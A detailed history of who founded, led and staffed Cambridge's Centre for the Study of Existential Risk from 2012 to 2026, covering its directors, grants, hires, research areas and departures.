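# Who has led and staffed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, from 2012 to 2026

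## Who founded the centre, and when did it begin work?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its staff study existential risks, which could cause human extinction or, on wider definitions, the permanent collapse of civilisation or the loss of humanity's potential. They also study global catastrophic risks, which could cause very great harm worldwide but need not end in extinction, such as a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people. Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn announced the centre in November 2012. Researchers were already studying the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had led since 2005. CSER's first manager came from FHI.

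Price, the philosopher among the three, did not always define existential risk the same way. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), he confined it to risks that are "our fault" because they arise from human technologies. He set aside asteroids and volcanoes because scientists had studied them comparatively well and they were probably the smaller danger. By about 2017, in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the centre's funders, he included anything that would set people back to the dark ages. He also argued against a sharp distinction between existential and catastrophic risks, since researchers ask much the same questions about both. He still saw one reason to name extinction separately, which he took from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. A disease that kills everyone may seem nearly the same as one that kills 98 per cent of people, but it also prevents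 the existence of everyone who might have lived later.

Four people have run the centre day to day. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a geneticist by training, has done so under three titles. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his executive directorship from October 2014. Catherine Rhodes succeeded him in that post, and CSER's *Catherine Rhodes* gives her dates. In May 2023, CSER described Ó hÉigeartaigh as interim director. CSER (2023) announced Matthew Connelly as director from July 2023, and S. M. Amadae took up the post in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

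| Head of the centre | Title | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Acting manager | August 2013 to October 2014 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director | October 2014 to 2019 |
| Catherine Rhodes | Executive director | 2019 to 2021 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Interim director | until July 2023 |
| Matthew Connelly | Director | July 2023 to January 2025 |
| S. M. Amadae | Director | from March 2025 |

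### The three founders

In 2011 Price was about to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge, after some years at the University of Sydney. The Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* reports that, while in Copenhagen for a conference, he shared a taxi to the conference dinner with Tallinn, a software engineer and co-founder of Skype. Price asked what Tallinn was working on. Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds, and that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from heart disease or cancer.

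Price knew the argument behind this. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested in the 1960s that machines able to improve themselves might quickly become far more intelligent than people. Price was struck to hear it from somebody with his feet "so firmly on the ground in the software business". He was not fully persuaded, and wrote in 2013 that he had yet to see a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn had been that day. He accepted the weaker view that intelligence may well escape the limits of biology, and that nobody has good reason to be confident that humans would come through the change in reasonable shape.

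Price already knew Rees at Cambridge. Rees, a cosmologist, was then master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. He had published *Our Final Century*, a book on catastrophic risk, in 2003, and was more worried about biotechnology than about computers. Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles, and took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity.

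Price held a chair at the university and was willing to organise, Rees had a scientific reputation and two decades' worth of contacts in government and the academies, and Tallinn provided the first money. This combination suited the problem as the founders saw it. When the University of Cambridge announced the plan in November 2012, Price conceded that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction. He said this was part of the point, because if the risks were real, ignoring them because they sounded silly added to the danger. An old scientific university could lend the subject "prominence and academic respectability".

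### From announcement to institution

According to the announcement, the three had come together "to propose" a centre and were still "aiming to establish" it. They had no premises and no long-term funding. Journalists covered the story anyway, and by the following summer people who had read about the launch were asking what had happened since.

The early work was mostly grant-writing. Soon after the launch, Price approached FHI about raising money together, and in January 2013 the two groups applied to the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, for a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The grant would have paid for a sizeable five-year research programme led jointly by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, whom the applicants brought in for his work on sustainability and on what people owe to later generations.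 The application passed the first two rounds, and a final decision was due at the end of the year.

In August 2013 the centre gained a host and a manager, as Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to house CSER and handle its logistics, and the university's Centre for Science and Policy offered help with government contacts. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI's research programmes, would act as manager for six to twelve months under the guidance of the three founders. He stayed at Oxford while Tallinn's seed donation paid for part of his time, and FHI used that money to hire part-time staff who took over some of his work there. The donation also covered lectures, workshops, public outreach and time spent on fundraising.

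By then, well-known people were joining the centre's advisory board. Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers had joined by August 2013. The University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014) also lists the physicist Max Tegmark and Elon Musk. None of the board's members worked at the centre, so the board made it look larger than it was.

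The European bid failed. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that it got to a very late stage and that reviewers had ranked it very highly, but he called it a long shot from the start because the applicants wanted a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. A second application, to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, also failed that autumn. He concluded that private foundations were more likely to provide funding and planned to approach several early in 2014. The European council later funded similar work at Oxford. In August 2015 it gave Bostrom €2 million to look for a better guide to decisions about speculative catastrophes than the precautionary principle, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). That grant was for a separate project and gave CSER no money to hire staff.

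One reader of the update asked why the organisers did not simply put in their own money and time, and complained of seeing more fighting for funds than work on the risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that they were doing both. But Price and Rees were not rich enough to fund a research centre, and Tallinn was also supporting FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought that a centre funded by grants from respected academic bodies would look more reputable than one funded by its founders, which fits what Price had said at the launch about respectability. The centre had expected to hire a full research team in spring 2014 if the European money came through. It did not, and relying on grants meant waiting about a year longer.

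In February 2014 Price, Rees and Tallinn presented the centre to the public in a Cambridge lecture hall (*Existential Risk*, 2014). Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a case study for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser, and that September the centre's advisers spent a day with German policymakers and the heads of German research networks. The people who did this work had other jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh became executive director in October 2014 but kept his Oxford post until April 2015.

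### 2012 or 2015?

The University of Cambridge has given both 2012 and 2015 as the year the centre began. *Existential Risk*, its case study for the 2021 national assessment of university research, says the founders started the centre in November 2012. *Director (Fixed term)*, its 2024 advertisement for a new head, says the centre was "established in 2015".

Neither document explains its choice of date, but the centre's history does. The centre was announced in November 2012, and its first large grants allowed it to employ researchers in 2015. The staff list in the case study supports this. It lists Price and Dasgupta with the dates of their own professorships, and the earliest start date among the people who came to Cambridge to work at CSER is Ó hÉigeartaigh's, in April 2015. There is also a good case for a year between the two. By August 2013 the centre had a host, some money and part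 of a manager's time, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote then that its establishment could become official. In his CV he dates his work setting it up to 2013–2015.

The choice of founding year slightly affects what the centre can take credit for. The University of Cambridge lists among CSER's achievements a workshop on sustainability that Dasgupta helped to organise at the Vatican in May 2014, after which he urged the Pope to speak about climate change. This belongs to the centre's record if it dates from 2012, but if it dates from 2015, Dasgupta did this work as an eminent economist who was about to become closely involved with a new centre. The later date is more useful for describing who staffed CSER.

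### Who answered for what

In the early years no single person was in charge. The founders set the centre's direction. Price and Rees recruited advisers, met funders, dealt with the university and spoke to the press. Tallinn also made connections, and even helped to design the website until Ó hÉigeartaigh decided this was a poor use of Tallinn's time. The manager answered the general email, drafted applications and dealt with the bureaucracy. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that this arrangement was efficient because the founders could make connections that he could not, and would lose influence if they gave up their positions to do the legwork.

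As the centre grew, this division continued in two paid roles. Price, the academic director, was the senior professor responsible for the scholarship. The executive director ran the centre, raised money and recruited staff. Price told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that he was not a specialist in AI or in any of the sciences the centre dealt with. He called himself "an enabler" engaged in "academic engineering", by which he meant building a community that linked scholars across disciplines and extended into government and technology companies.

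The title still mattered, however. Ó hÉigeartaigh had completed his doctorate only in 2012. His CV lists him as a co-investigator on all four of its grants, although he also writes there that he led much of the fundraising. It seems a young manager could win money for a Cambridge centre, but he did so alongside more senior academics.

Dasgupta chaired the management board, which oversaw the staff. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, from 2019, is a public version of the report the staff sent to the board. It covers policy advice, new researchers, workshops and publications since the previous report in October 2018. A board that reads such reports twice a year can question and advise, but it is hardly in a position to run a research programme. The executive director still made the daily decisions.

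The post of director, first held permanently by Connelly, combined most of this work. In its 2024 advertisement, the University of Cambridge sought one person to lead the centre, maintain its research reputation, raise funds, oversee operations and secure its future within the university. Applicants needed an international research record and fundraising experience. Earlier, the centre had relied on Price for the research record and on Ó hÉigeartaigh for much of the fundraising experience.

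### The founders' later roles

Price had left by then. At the time of the Templeton interview, around 2017, he was still academic director of both CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), an AI research centre that grew out of CSER. He retired from his Cambridge chair in 2020 and led CFI until October 2021, according to CFI's *Huw Price*. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay on how to treat unlikely disasters, Price (2023) described himself as "previously" academic director of both centres. He therefore gave up the CSER post between about 2017 and October 2023, most likely when he retired.

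Nobody seems to have succeeded Price as academic director. CSER's team page in January 2025 listed a director and a deputy director but no academic director, and Price was not on the advisory board. He had kept up his connection with the centre for a while. His 2023 essay grew out of a paper he wrote with Connelly in the month Connelly took over, and he thanked Rees and CSER's Haydn Belfield for their comments.

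Sources differ on whether Dasgupta was a founder. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Sir Partha Dasgupta* calls him a co-founder of CSER. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* uses the university's usual description of the founders as a philosopher, a scientist and a software entrepreneur, which excludes Dasgupta, an economist. He was not one of the three who launched the centre, but calling him a co-founder is understandable because he joined the funding bid within weeks of the announcement and later chaired the board. His name, too, is missing from the advisory board of January 2025.

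Rees and Tallinn were both still on it, as co-founders. Rees has been the more visible at Cambridge. In 2023 he spoke in favour of Connelly's appointment and edited a textbook with three of the centre's researchers, *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). Tallinn has contributed more through money and contacts abroad. In 2017, for instance, he helped organise a workshop in the United States where one team played out ways that AI might go wrong and another looked for ways to stop it. CSER's staff supplied some of the scenarios.

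## How did the centre grow under Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, up to 2019?

When Ó hÉigeartaigh became executive director in October 2014, the centre had no researchers. In April 2015 a writer for the Future of Life Institute called it "a meeting of minds" that did not yet exist as a physical place. By October 2015 it had two researchers in Cambridge and a full-time executive director, and Huw Price split his working time equally between the centre and the philosophy faculty.

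Besides raising money and recruiting, Ó hÉigeartaigh worked out the research plan with the founders, according to his profile at CRASSH. He also did some research on where AI and other new technologies were heading.

### The grants of 2015

In his CV from about this time, Ó hÉigeartaigh lists four grants totalling £3.9 million. The largest, £1.8 million from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, ran from October 2015 to September 2018. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* names Price as the project's leader. The project concerned the danger that new technologies, such as engineered organisms or advanced AI, could give very few people the power to do catastrophic harm, or put that power beyond human control. The researchers planned to start from a rough model of how to study and manage such risks, put parts of it into practice, and correct it as they learned.

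A companion project, Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk, had £0.8 million from several funders and was due to last two years. Another £0.3 million, from a funder the CV does not name, paid for work on technological risk and the global environment. The remaining £1 million was for a research centre on AI policy that Cambridge shared with Oxford, so CSER could not spend all of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that this money came from the Future of Life Institute's AI safety programme, which Elon Musk had financed.

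### Whom the money could hire

The companion project allowed the centre some freedom. In March, CSER (2015) advertised up to four posts on it and invited applicants to propose their own research. The centre also listed some subjects of its own, including the ethics of extreme risk. *Postdoctoral researcher*, a notice on the philosophy jobs board PhilJobs, particularly invited philosophers to apply to work on that subject. The centre hired three people. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, came from Google, and Yang Liu, a logician and decision theorist, came from Columbia University. Bonnie Wintle came from an Australian centre for biosecurity risk analysis and specialised in horizon-scanning, which uses groups of experts to spot new dangers early.

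The Templeton grant left much less choice. CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) set out posts whose subjects the project had already fixed:

- how to judge the value of preventing very unlikely but enormous losses, and whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis can do it;
- whether the habits and rewards of scientific work are badly suited to managing extreme risk;
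- how to make the developers of powerful technologies more careful without discouraging innovation;
- an academic project manager, to coordinate the research and help raise money.

Philosophers and social scientists could apply for any of the research posts, but a virologist or a machine-learning engineer would have fitted only the one on innovation. S. J. Beard worked on valuation, Adrian Currie worked on scientific culture, and Catherine Rhodes combined project management with research on biological risk. Julius Weitzdörfer, who worked on law and governance, fits the innovation post best. The centre also deliberately favoured academics. In a piece for CSER that October, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that the centre was building its reputation inside a traditional university and expected to hire mostly people with doctorates.

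| Researcher | Subject in 2016 | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | Classifying global catastrophe scenarios | September 2015 |
| Yang Liu | Decision theory for advanced AI | October 2015 |
| Bonnie Wintle | Horizon-scanning | due February 2016 |
| Catherine Rhodes | Biological risk, project management | by August 2016 |
| Julius Weitzdörfer | Law, governance and catastrophe | by August 2016 |
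| S. J. Beard | Population ethics, future generations | by August 2016 |
| Adrian Currie | Extreme risk and the culture of science | by August 2016 |
| Tatsuya Amano | Catastrophic environmental risk | due September 2016 |

In CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that the centre grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. He named seven people besides Price and himself, so the eighth must be one of those two or Amano, who had not yet started. The centre came close to the nine or ten postdoctoral researchers he had hoped for.

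Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged weaknesses in this team. The first successful grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, partly, he said, because of the centre's early leadership, reputation and opportunities. He expected later grants to pay for more scientists and technology specialists. Most of the grants also could not be used to hire administrative, communications or fundraising staff. He had already called the project manager's post the centre's biggest bottleneck in 2015, and even after Rhodes arrived he was looking for another project manager and an administrator. He apologised to readers in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, for being out of touch during a year of very heavy work.

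The more serious problem was that the centre had committed all its grant money, and without new grants its overall funding would end in September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore made raising money for the years after 2018 his main long-term goal and did not plan to expand the centre much further.

### Why AI got a centre of its own

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). This was the largest grant that Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh won that year, worth more than two and a half times as much as CSER's four grants together. They had developed the proposal at CSER, but planned CFI as a separate centre with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley.

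Ó hÉigeartaigh gave scope as the reason. CSER was interested in AI catastrophe and superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. CFI would keep long-term safety at its core but would also study autonomous weapons, different kinds of intelligence and the benefits AI might bring. Much of that work would have been hard to justify in a centre for existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh also hoped that CFI's ten-year grant would persuade good researchers that they could make a career in the field, which was more than CSER could promise with projects of two or three years.

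The new centre was due to open in October 2016 and to recruit five postdoctoral researchers in Cambridge to work on subjects from technical AI safety to policy. CSER had planned to hire an AI policy researcher that spring, but by the summer it was saying only that it might hire one if the right candidate appeared. Of CSER's first eight recruits, only Liu had come to work mainly on AI, and Liu's questions were abstract. For instance, Liu and Price asked whether people who are still deciding what to do can put a probability on their own choice. They concluded that philosophers who disagreed about this were often using the same words differently.

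Price became director of CFI and stayed on as academic director of CSER. He had only ever given CSER half of his time, and he now had a larger centre to lead as well. He remained involved in CSER's research. He and Liu ran a workshop on decision theory and AI in Munich in July 2018 and planned another for August 2019. But formal responsibility for the research seems to have moved towards Ó hÉigeartaigh. He had been a co-investigator on the 2015 grants, but his later CRASSH profile, which includes work from 2018, lists him as principal investigator on the centre's research projects, the person who answers for them to the funder. Titles are weak evidence of who did the work, but this change would be expected if Price had less time.

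The two centres continued to share people. Jess Whittlestone, a postdoctoral researcher at CFI, had also joined CSER by spring 2019 for a project combining foresight with AI ethics and policy. Zoe Cremer, a visiting student based at CFI, worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on models of AI progress and attended CSER's research meetings. In May 2018, a joint team ran one of the four tracks of a United Nations summit on AI. In 2019, Ó hÉigeartaigh and CFI's Stephen Cave argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that it was a mistake to divide AI concerns into near-term and long-term camps. The two centres had been set up partly along that division, and shared appointments were a practical way to work across it.

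### New staff and the 2018 deadline

The centre first hired help with operations, appointing Haydn Belfield as academic project manager by April 2017 (CSER, 2017). By then it was also preparing to move office and had won a grant to expand its work on biological risk and the governance of biotechnology. Lalitha Sundaram joined the same year to work on biological risk, after research posts in pathology at Cambridge and in global health at King's College London, according to the European Forum Alpbach.

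By autumn 2018 members of the first cohort were leaving. Currie left in September for a lectureship at Exeter, and Amano left in January 2019 for a fellowship at the University of Queensland. Both had been on fixed-term contracts and had spent only two or three years at the centre. In its November 2018 report to the management board, CSER announced several replacements and additions. Luke Kemp, whose background was in international relations and climate policy, took over the horizon-scanning work. Lauren Holt, a zoologist and ecologist, would help Sundaram with a project on extreme risks from chronic disease. Asaf Tzachor was coming for about a year to study how the world's food supply might fail. The centre had also recruited an academic programme manager and an administrator, Clare Arnstein, who was then working in the vice-chancellor's office.

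Ellen Quigley joined in early 2019. She studied how large investors such as pension funds and university endowments could reduce climate and biodiversity risks, and Cambridge's business school paid part of her salary. The shift towards the sciences that Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted in 2016 happened only in part. Sundaram and Holt were life scientists, but Kemp, Quigley and Whittlestone worked on policy, institutions or ethics. There is no dated headcount for these years to compare with the headcount of eight in August 2016. CSER's website has given a figure of fourteen for the full-time team, but without a date.

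All this hiring took place around the month when the money was due to run out. The clearest sign that the centre had secured more in time is its advertisement for a *Horizon-scanning and Foresight Research Associate*, which closed on 16 September 2018. The post was funded until the end of August 2020, although it belonged to the Templeton programme, whose original grant was due to end two weeks after the advertisement closed. Either the foundation had extended its support or the centre had found other money to continue the programme. Smaller sources also helped: the 2017 grant for biological risk, money from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences for the chronic disease project, and posts whose cost CSER shared with other parts of the university.

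The Templeton World Charity Foundation, CSER's largest funder in 2015, went on to fund a successor project, A Science of Global Risk, under Martin Rees, and described the first project as its pilot. In November 2019 CSER was advertising a post on the new project, funded until November 2022, and the foundation was still one of the centre's main funders. So the centre survived by replacing one fixed-term grant with another, and its researchers remained on contracts of a few years.

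### Four research areas

In its spring 2019 report to the board, CSER divided its research into biological risks, the global environment, artificial intelligence, and "Managing Extreme Technological Risks". The last area, which had nearly the same title as the Templeton grant, covered methods and questions common to many dangers. For example, Avin and colleagues proposed classifying catastrophe scenarios by the critical systems they would damage, how the harm would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. This could reveal that two scenarios with quite different causes share a weak point, so that a government could prepare for both at once. Currie, whose work also fell in this area, argued that research on existential risk needs unusual creativity and that the rewards in modern science discourage it.

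The work on biological risk was closer to policy. Rhodes studied the rules that scientists and governments should apply to dangerous experiments, and spoke at an event in Parliament about whether Britain was ready for a pandemic. Sundaram was helping South African groups develop cheap tests for viruses.

Some of the environmental research had little to do with extinction. Amano and at least twenty others wrote a 2018 paper in *Nature Sustainability* on high-yield farming. They compared the environmental costs of farming methods per unit of food produced, whereas critics of intensive farming usually look at the damage per hectare. Methods that needed less land often did less harm in other ways too, such as emitting less greenhouse gas. They warned that few studies had measured both yields and harms, and that the benefit depends on stopping farms from spreading onto the land saved. Quigley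 published a report on how newspapers rank business schools, and four days later the *Financial Times* announced a complete review of its method. CSER counted this among its achievements, though two dozen business leaders had also written to the newspaper in support of a change.

In AI, the centre's best-known publication was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which Avin wrote with Miles Brundage of FHI and a large group that included researchers from OpenAI. Avin, who had come to CSER to study catastrophes in general, was a joint lead author. The report focused on current and near-future AI rather than superintelligence, and described how criminals, governments and others could misuse it, for example to automate cyberattacks, turn drones into weapons or tailor propaganda to individuals. This was much closer to the broad agenda Ó hÉigeartaigh had set out for CFI than to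 the one he had described for CSER in 2015.

It also gave the centre an audience in government. CSER told its board that Avin had presented the findings to the British Cabinet Office, an American national laboratory and the Dutch embassy. Belfield and Avin then drew on the recommendations when they commented on the European Union's draft ethics guidelines for AI. In the spring 2019 report, CSER said this advice had helped to influence the guidelines and so affected "behaviour across Europe". That is a large claim for one response to a public draft, and the staff were making it to the board that oversaw them. The invitations to speak are better evidence that officials were paying attention.

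## Who led the centre from 2019 to 2023, and who left?

Catherine Rhodes became executive director in April 2019. In its report that September, CSER wrote that she had "primary responsibility for leadership and management" of the centre's research and operations. Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed on as co-director. CSER did not explain how the two posts related to each other, and later profiles of him omit the co-director title. S. J. Beard became academic programme manager, while Haydn Belfield and Clare Arnstein stayed in their existing roles.

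CSER gave no reason for the change either. Ó hÉigeartaigh spent much of the following summer on AI. He helped organise a safety workshop at a large AI conference, sat on working groups of the Partnership on AI (an industry and non-profit association), and led a workshop with Price and Liu on trust between China and the West. The new arrangement probably gave him more time for such work, but neither he nor the centre said this was its purpose.

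Rhodes came from international relations. She did her doctorate at Bradford, within a project to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, and later spent seven years at a science ethics institute in Manchester, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Catherine Rhodes*. She was interested in how dangerous technologies combine with weak or missing rules. In 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic, she contributed to three submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into Britain's readiness for new infectious diseases and biological weapons.

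### Money until 2024

When Rhodes took over, the centre had only just avoided running out of money. By February 2020 it had announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, which funds research at Cambridge, along with matching donations and several renewals (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2020). Together these would pay for its research programmes from 2019 to 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh deserves part of the credit, since the centre had already told its board in late 2018 that fundraising for the next stage was going well.

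The new money came with different terms. The Isaac Newton Trust paid for a post on global justice until 2023, and the Grantham Foundation paid for three years of work on population and the environment. A post on responsible innovation, funded mostly by Templeton, lasted only twelve months. Another grant, which ran until August 2024, gave the centre a freedom it had not had with the Templeton posts of 2015. It could recruit up to four researchers from any relevant field, including people who might start something new.

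Nine researchers joined or changed posts in 2020, according to that February report and a second report covering May to September (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2020).

| Researcher | Work at the centre | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Lara Mani | Communicating global risk | January 2020 |
| Catherine Richards | Assisting Martin Rees | January 2020 |
| Clarissa Rios Rojas | Public policy for global risk | March 2020 |
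| John Burden | Measuring the generality and capability of AI | due July 2020 |
| Freya Jephcott | Unnoticed epidemics, outbreak response | by September 2020 |
| Tom Hobson | Military use of new technologies, especially biological ones | by September 2020 |
| Matthijs Maas | International governance of AI | by September 2020 |
| Alex McLaughlin | Global justice and existential risk | by September 2020 |
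| Jess Whittlestone | AI ethics and policy | by September 2020 |

Whittlestone, who already shared a project with the centre, moved there from CFI as a senior research associate. Several of the others started remotely because the pandemic had closed the office. The centre's international conference, planned for April 2020, took place online in November.

Maas wrote in *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work* that the centre had 28 people in April 2022. He did not say whom he counted, so the figure is only roughly comparable with the eight researchers of August 2016. Most of the identifiable recruitment between 2019 and 2022 happened under Rhodes.

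### Pandemics, food, volcanoes and climate

The range of subjects also grew. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues explained why in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, where they called it "dangerously simplistic" to take hazards one at a time. An earthquake becomes a major risk only if people have built infrastructure that it can bring down. With climate change, they found it more useful to ask how heat stress or rising seas might combine with food shortages, wars or attempts to engineer the climate than to ask whether either would be catastrophic alone.

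Almost any large problem can make another worse. This is a good reason for a centre for existential risk to employ people who know about food or finance, but it also makes it hard to say what the centre should leave out.

Most of the widening began before Rhodes took charge. Tzachor, Quigley and Sundaram had arrived under Ó hÉigeartaigh to work on food, finance and biological risk. After April 2019 the centre did more of this work, and it became more prominent. In 2020 the centre's researchers wrote about the mental health effects of Covid-19, which they thought nobody was assessing across the whole population, and about how to check the ethics of AI tools quickly enough for an emergency. Jephcott also brought experience of outbreaks from working with Médecins Sans Frontières and the World Health Organization.

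After her work on newspaper rankings, Quigley was appointed to work with Cambridge's chief financial officer on responsible investment. The centre published a report on whether the university should sell the fossil fuel holdings in its £3.5 billion of assets. The report covered the moral, political and financial arguments and ended with costed options. In March 2021 the centre promoted Quigley to senior research associate.

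Of the centre's subjects, volcanoes are the one that most plausibly started under Rhodes. The centre had published a paper on supervolcanoes from outside the centre in a 2018 special issue, but it had no volcano researcher. Mani, who came to work on communication, had written her doctorate on video games that teach people in the Caribbean about volcanic risk. In August 2021 she, Tzachor and Paul Cole of the University of Plymouth published a paper in *Nature Communications* on places where volcanoes lie close to undersea cables, shipping lanes and other infrastructure that the whole world uses. An eruption there might do global damage even if it were far too small to cool the planet.

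The best-known climate paper, *Climate Endgame*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022, after Rhodes had left. Luke Kemp and his co-authors argued that scientists had paid too little attention to the worst possible outcomes of warming, and proposed research into whether warming could lead to the collapse of societies or even human extinction.

*Climate Endgame* drew on several years of work at the centre under all three periods of leadership, so no one director can take sole credit for it. Kemp had arrived under Ó hÉigeartaigh. In May 2019, soon after Rhodes took over, Beard led a workshop on catastrophic climate change with two London think tanks. Beard, Kemp and five others then wrote a paper on how much climate change adds to global catastrophic risk. The centre's *CSER Report May* (2022) also lists a 2021 paper on how the Intergovernmental Panel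 on Climate Change represents higher levels of warming.

### The change of 2021

Rhodes stopped being executive director in 2021. Her profiles at CSER and the Centre for Science and Policy give neither a month nor a reason, and both describe her as still affiliated with CSER.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) reported that CSER was looking for a new deputy director to take "full operational responsibility" for daily work. The role overlapped with what Rhodes had been doing since 2019. The centre may have been preparing for her departure, or it may have wanted to relieve whoever was in charge of administration. Between May and September that year, Ó hÉigeartaigh met the cabinet minister Penny Mordaunt and the head of the government's emergency planning secretariat. That would fit with his having returned to run the centre, but he had also met officials when he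 was not running it.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called Ó hÉigeartaigh its interim director when it announced Connelly's appointment in May 2023. Later profiles list him as a former executive director, a title he held until 2019, but omit the interim post, which makes it hard to tell when his second term began. If he took over as soon as Rhodes left, he was interim director for at least a year and a half. The centre said he would then stay and concentrate more on AI governance and safety.

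The centre kept growing more varied during this second term. Paul Ingram joined as a second academic programme manager in late 2021, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER Report September*. He knew the field of disarmament and international security, and was soon explaining Russia's invasion of Ukraine to journalists. In early 2022, the centre gained three visitors, one of whom worked on volcanoes, and an administrative assistant for the sustainable finance team, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER Report January* (2022).

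### AI:FAR

Ó hÉigeartaigh already had his own programme to concentrate on. He directs AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a joint programme of CSER and CFI, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. It was running by March 2022, when Maas described it in a talk in the Bahamas. Some of the research Maas presented was several years older, so the programme seems to have gathered existing projects as well as starting new ones.

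Maas divided the work into safety, foresight and governance. On safety, Burden and the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo tried to replace the loose contrast between narrow and general AI with measurable quantities: how general and capable a system is, and how much control it has over its surroundings. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo jointly held the grant that funded Burden's post.

In their foresight work, Avin and others developed *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which players choose which AI technologies to research and then deal with the strategic consequences. Avin had run more than thirty scenario exercises by September 2019, some with people from leading AI companies. Whittlestone and Zoe Cremer worked on early warning signs of sudden progress in AI.

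As part of the governance work, Shin-Shin Hua and Belfield studied fourteen ways AI companies might cooperate on safety. Competition law could forbid some of these, because rivals who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Hua and Belfield worked out how companies might structure such agreements to avoid the problem.

AI:FAR brought researchers concerned with the long-term dangers into one team across both centres. They could share grants and co-authors, and their programme director was not always the director of CSER. A change in CSER's leadership therefore mattered less to its AI researchers than it would have in 2016.

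### Departures and expired contracts

Whittlestone is the clearest case of someone leaving for another employer. On 27 September 2021 she was still among the CSER staff who submitted *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) to the Cabinet Office, in response to the government's plans for a resilience strategy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, then welcomed her in a notice that the Longterm Wiki dates to 17 December. She and a colleague were its first recruits beyond the founders. The two organisations already worked together, and CSER had contributed to the think tank's *Future Proof* report that year.

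There is less information about most of the others. In January 2025, CSER's list of 29 alumni included Kemp, Quigley, Maas, McLaughlin, Rios Rojas and Richards. It gave former titles but no leaving dates or new employers, so some of the six may have left after Connelly arrived. Of the nine people in the table above, only Mani, Jephcott and Hobson were still on the staff then.

Many of these people probably left because their fixed-term contracts ended, but the advertised length of a contract doesn't reliably show when somebody left. Tzachor joined in late 2018, initially for about a year, but was still publishing with the centre's staff in the summer of 2021. Twenty of the 29 alumni, including Rhodes, were still research affiliates after leaving.

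### "Democratising Risk"

Kemp also co-wrote the centre's most awkward publication, *Democratising Risk* (2021), with Cremer, who was then at FHI. They attacked what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the oldest and by far the most influential way of studying existential risk. At FHI, Bostrom had done more than anyone to define that approach.

Cremer and Kemp traced the approach to three beliefs. Transhumanists think it would be good for people to become something beyond human, with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they think it is good to add happy people. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the very distant future. Together, these beliefs suggest that the worst possible outcome is losing a future containing vast numbers of happy posthumans.

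Cremer and Kemp objected first to Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which included a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They thought most people would find this strange. They also feared that anyone who believed so much was at stake might support dangerous measures to protect it.

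They wanted researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of what would be bad about extinction, borrow better methods from disaster research, and let a wider public judge their recommendations. They also objected to the field's dependence on a few very rich donors, and named Tallinn, CSER's co-founder, as an example.

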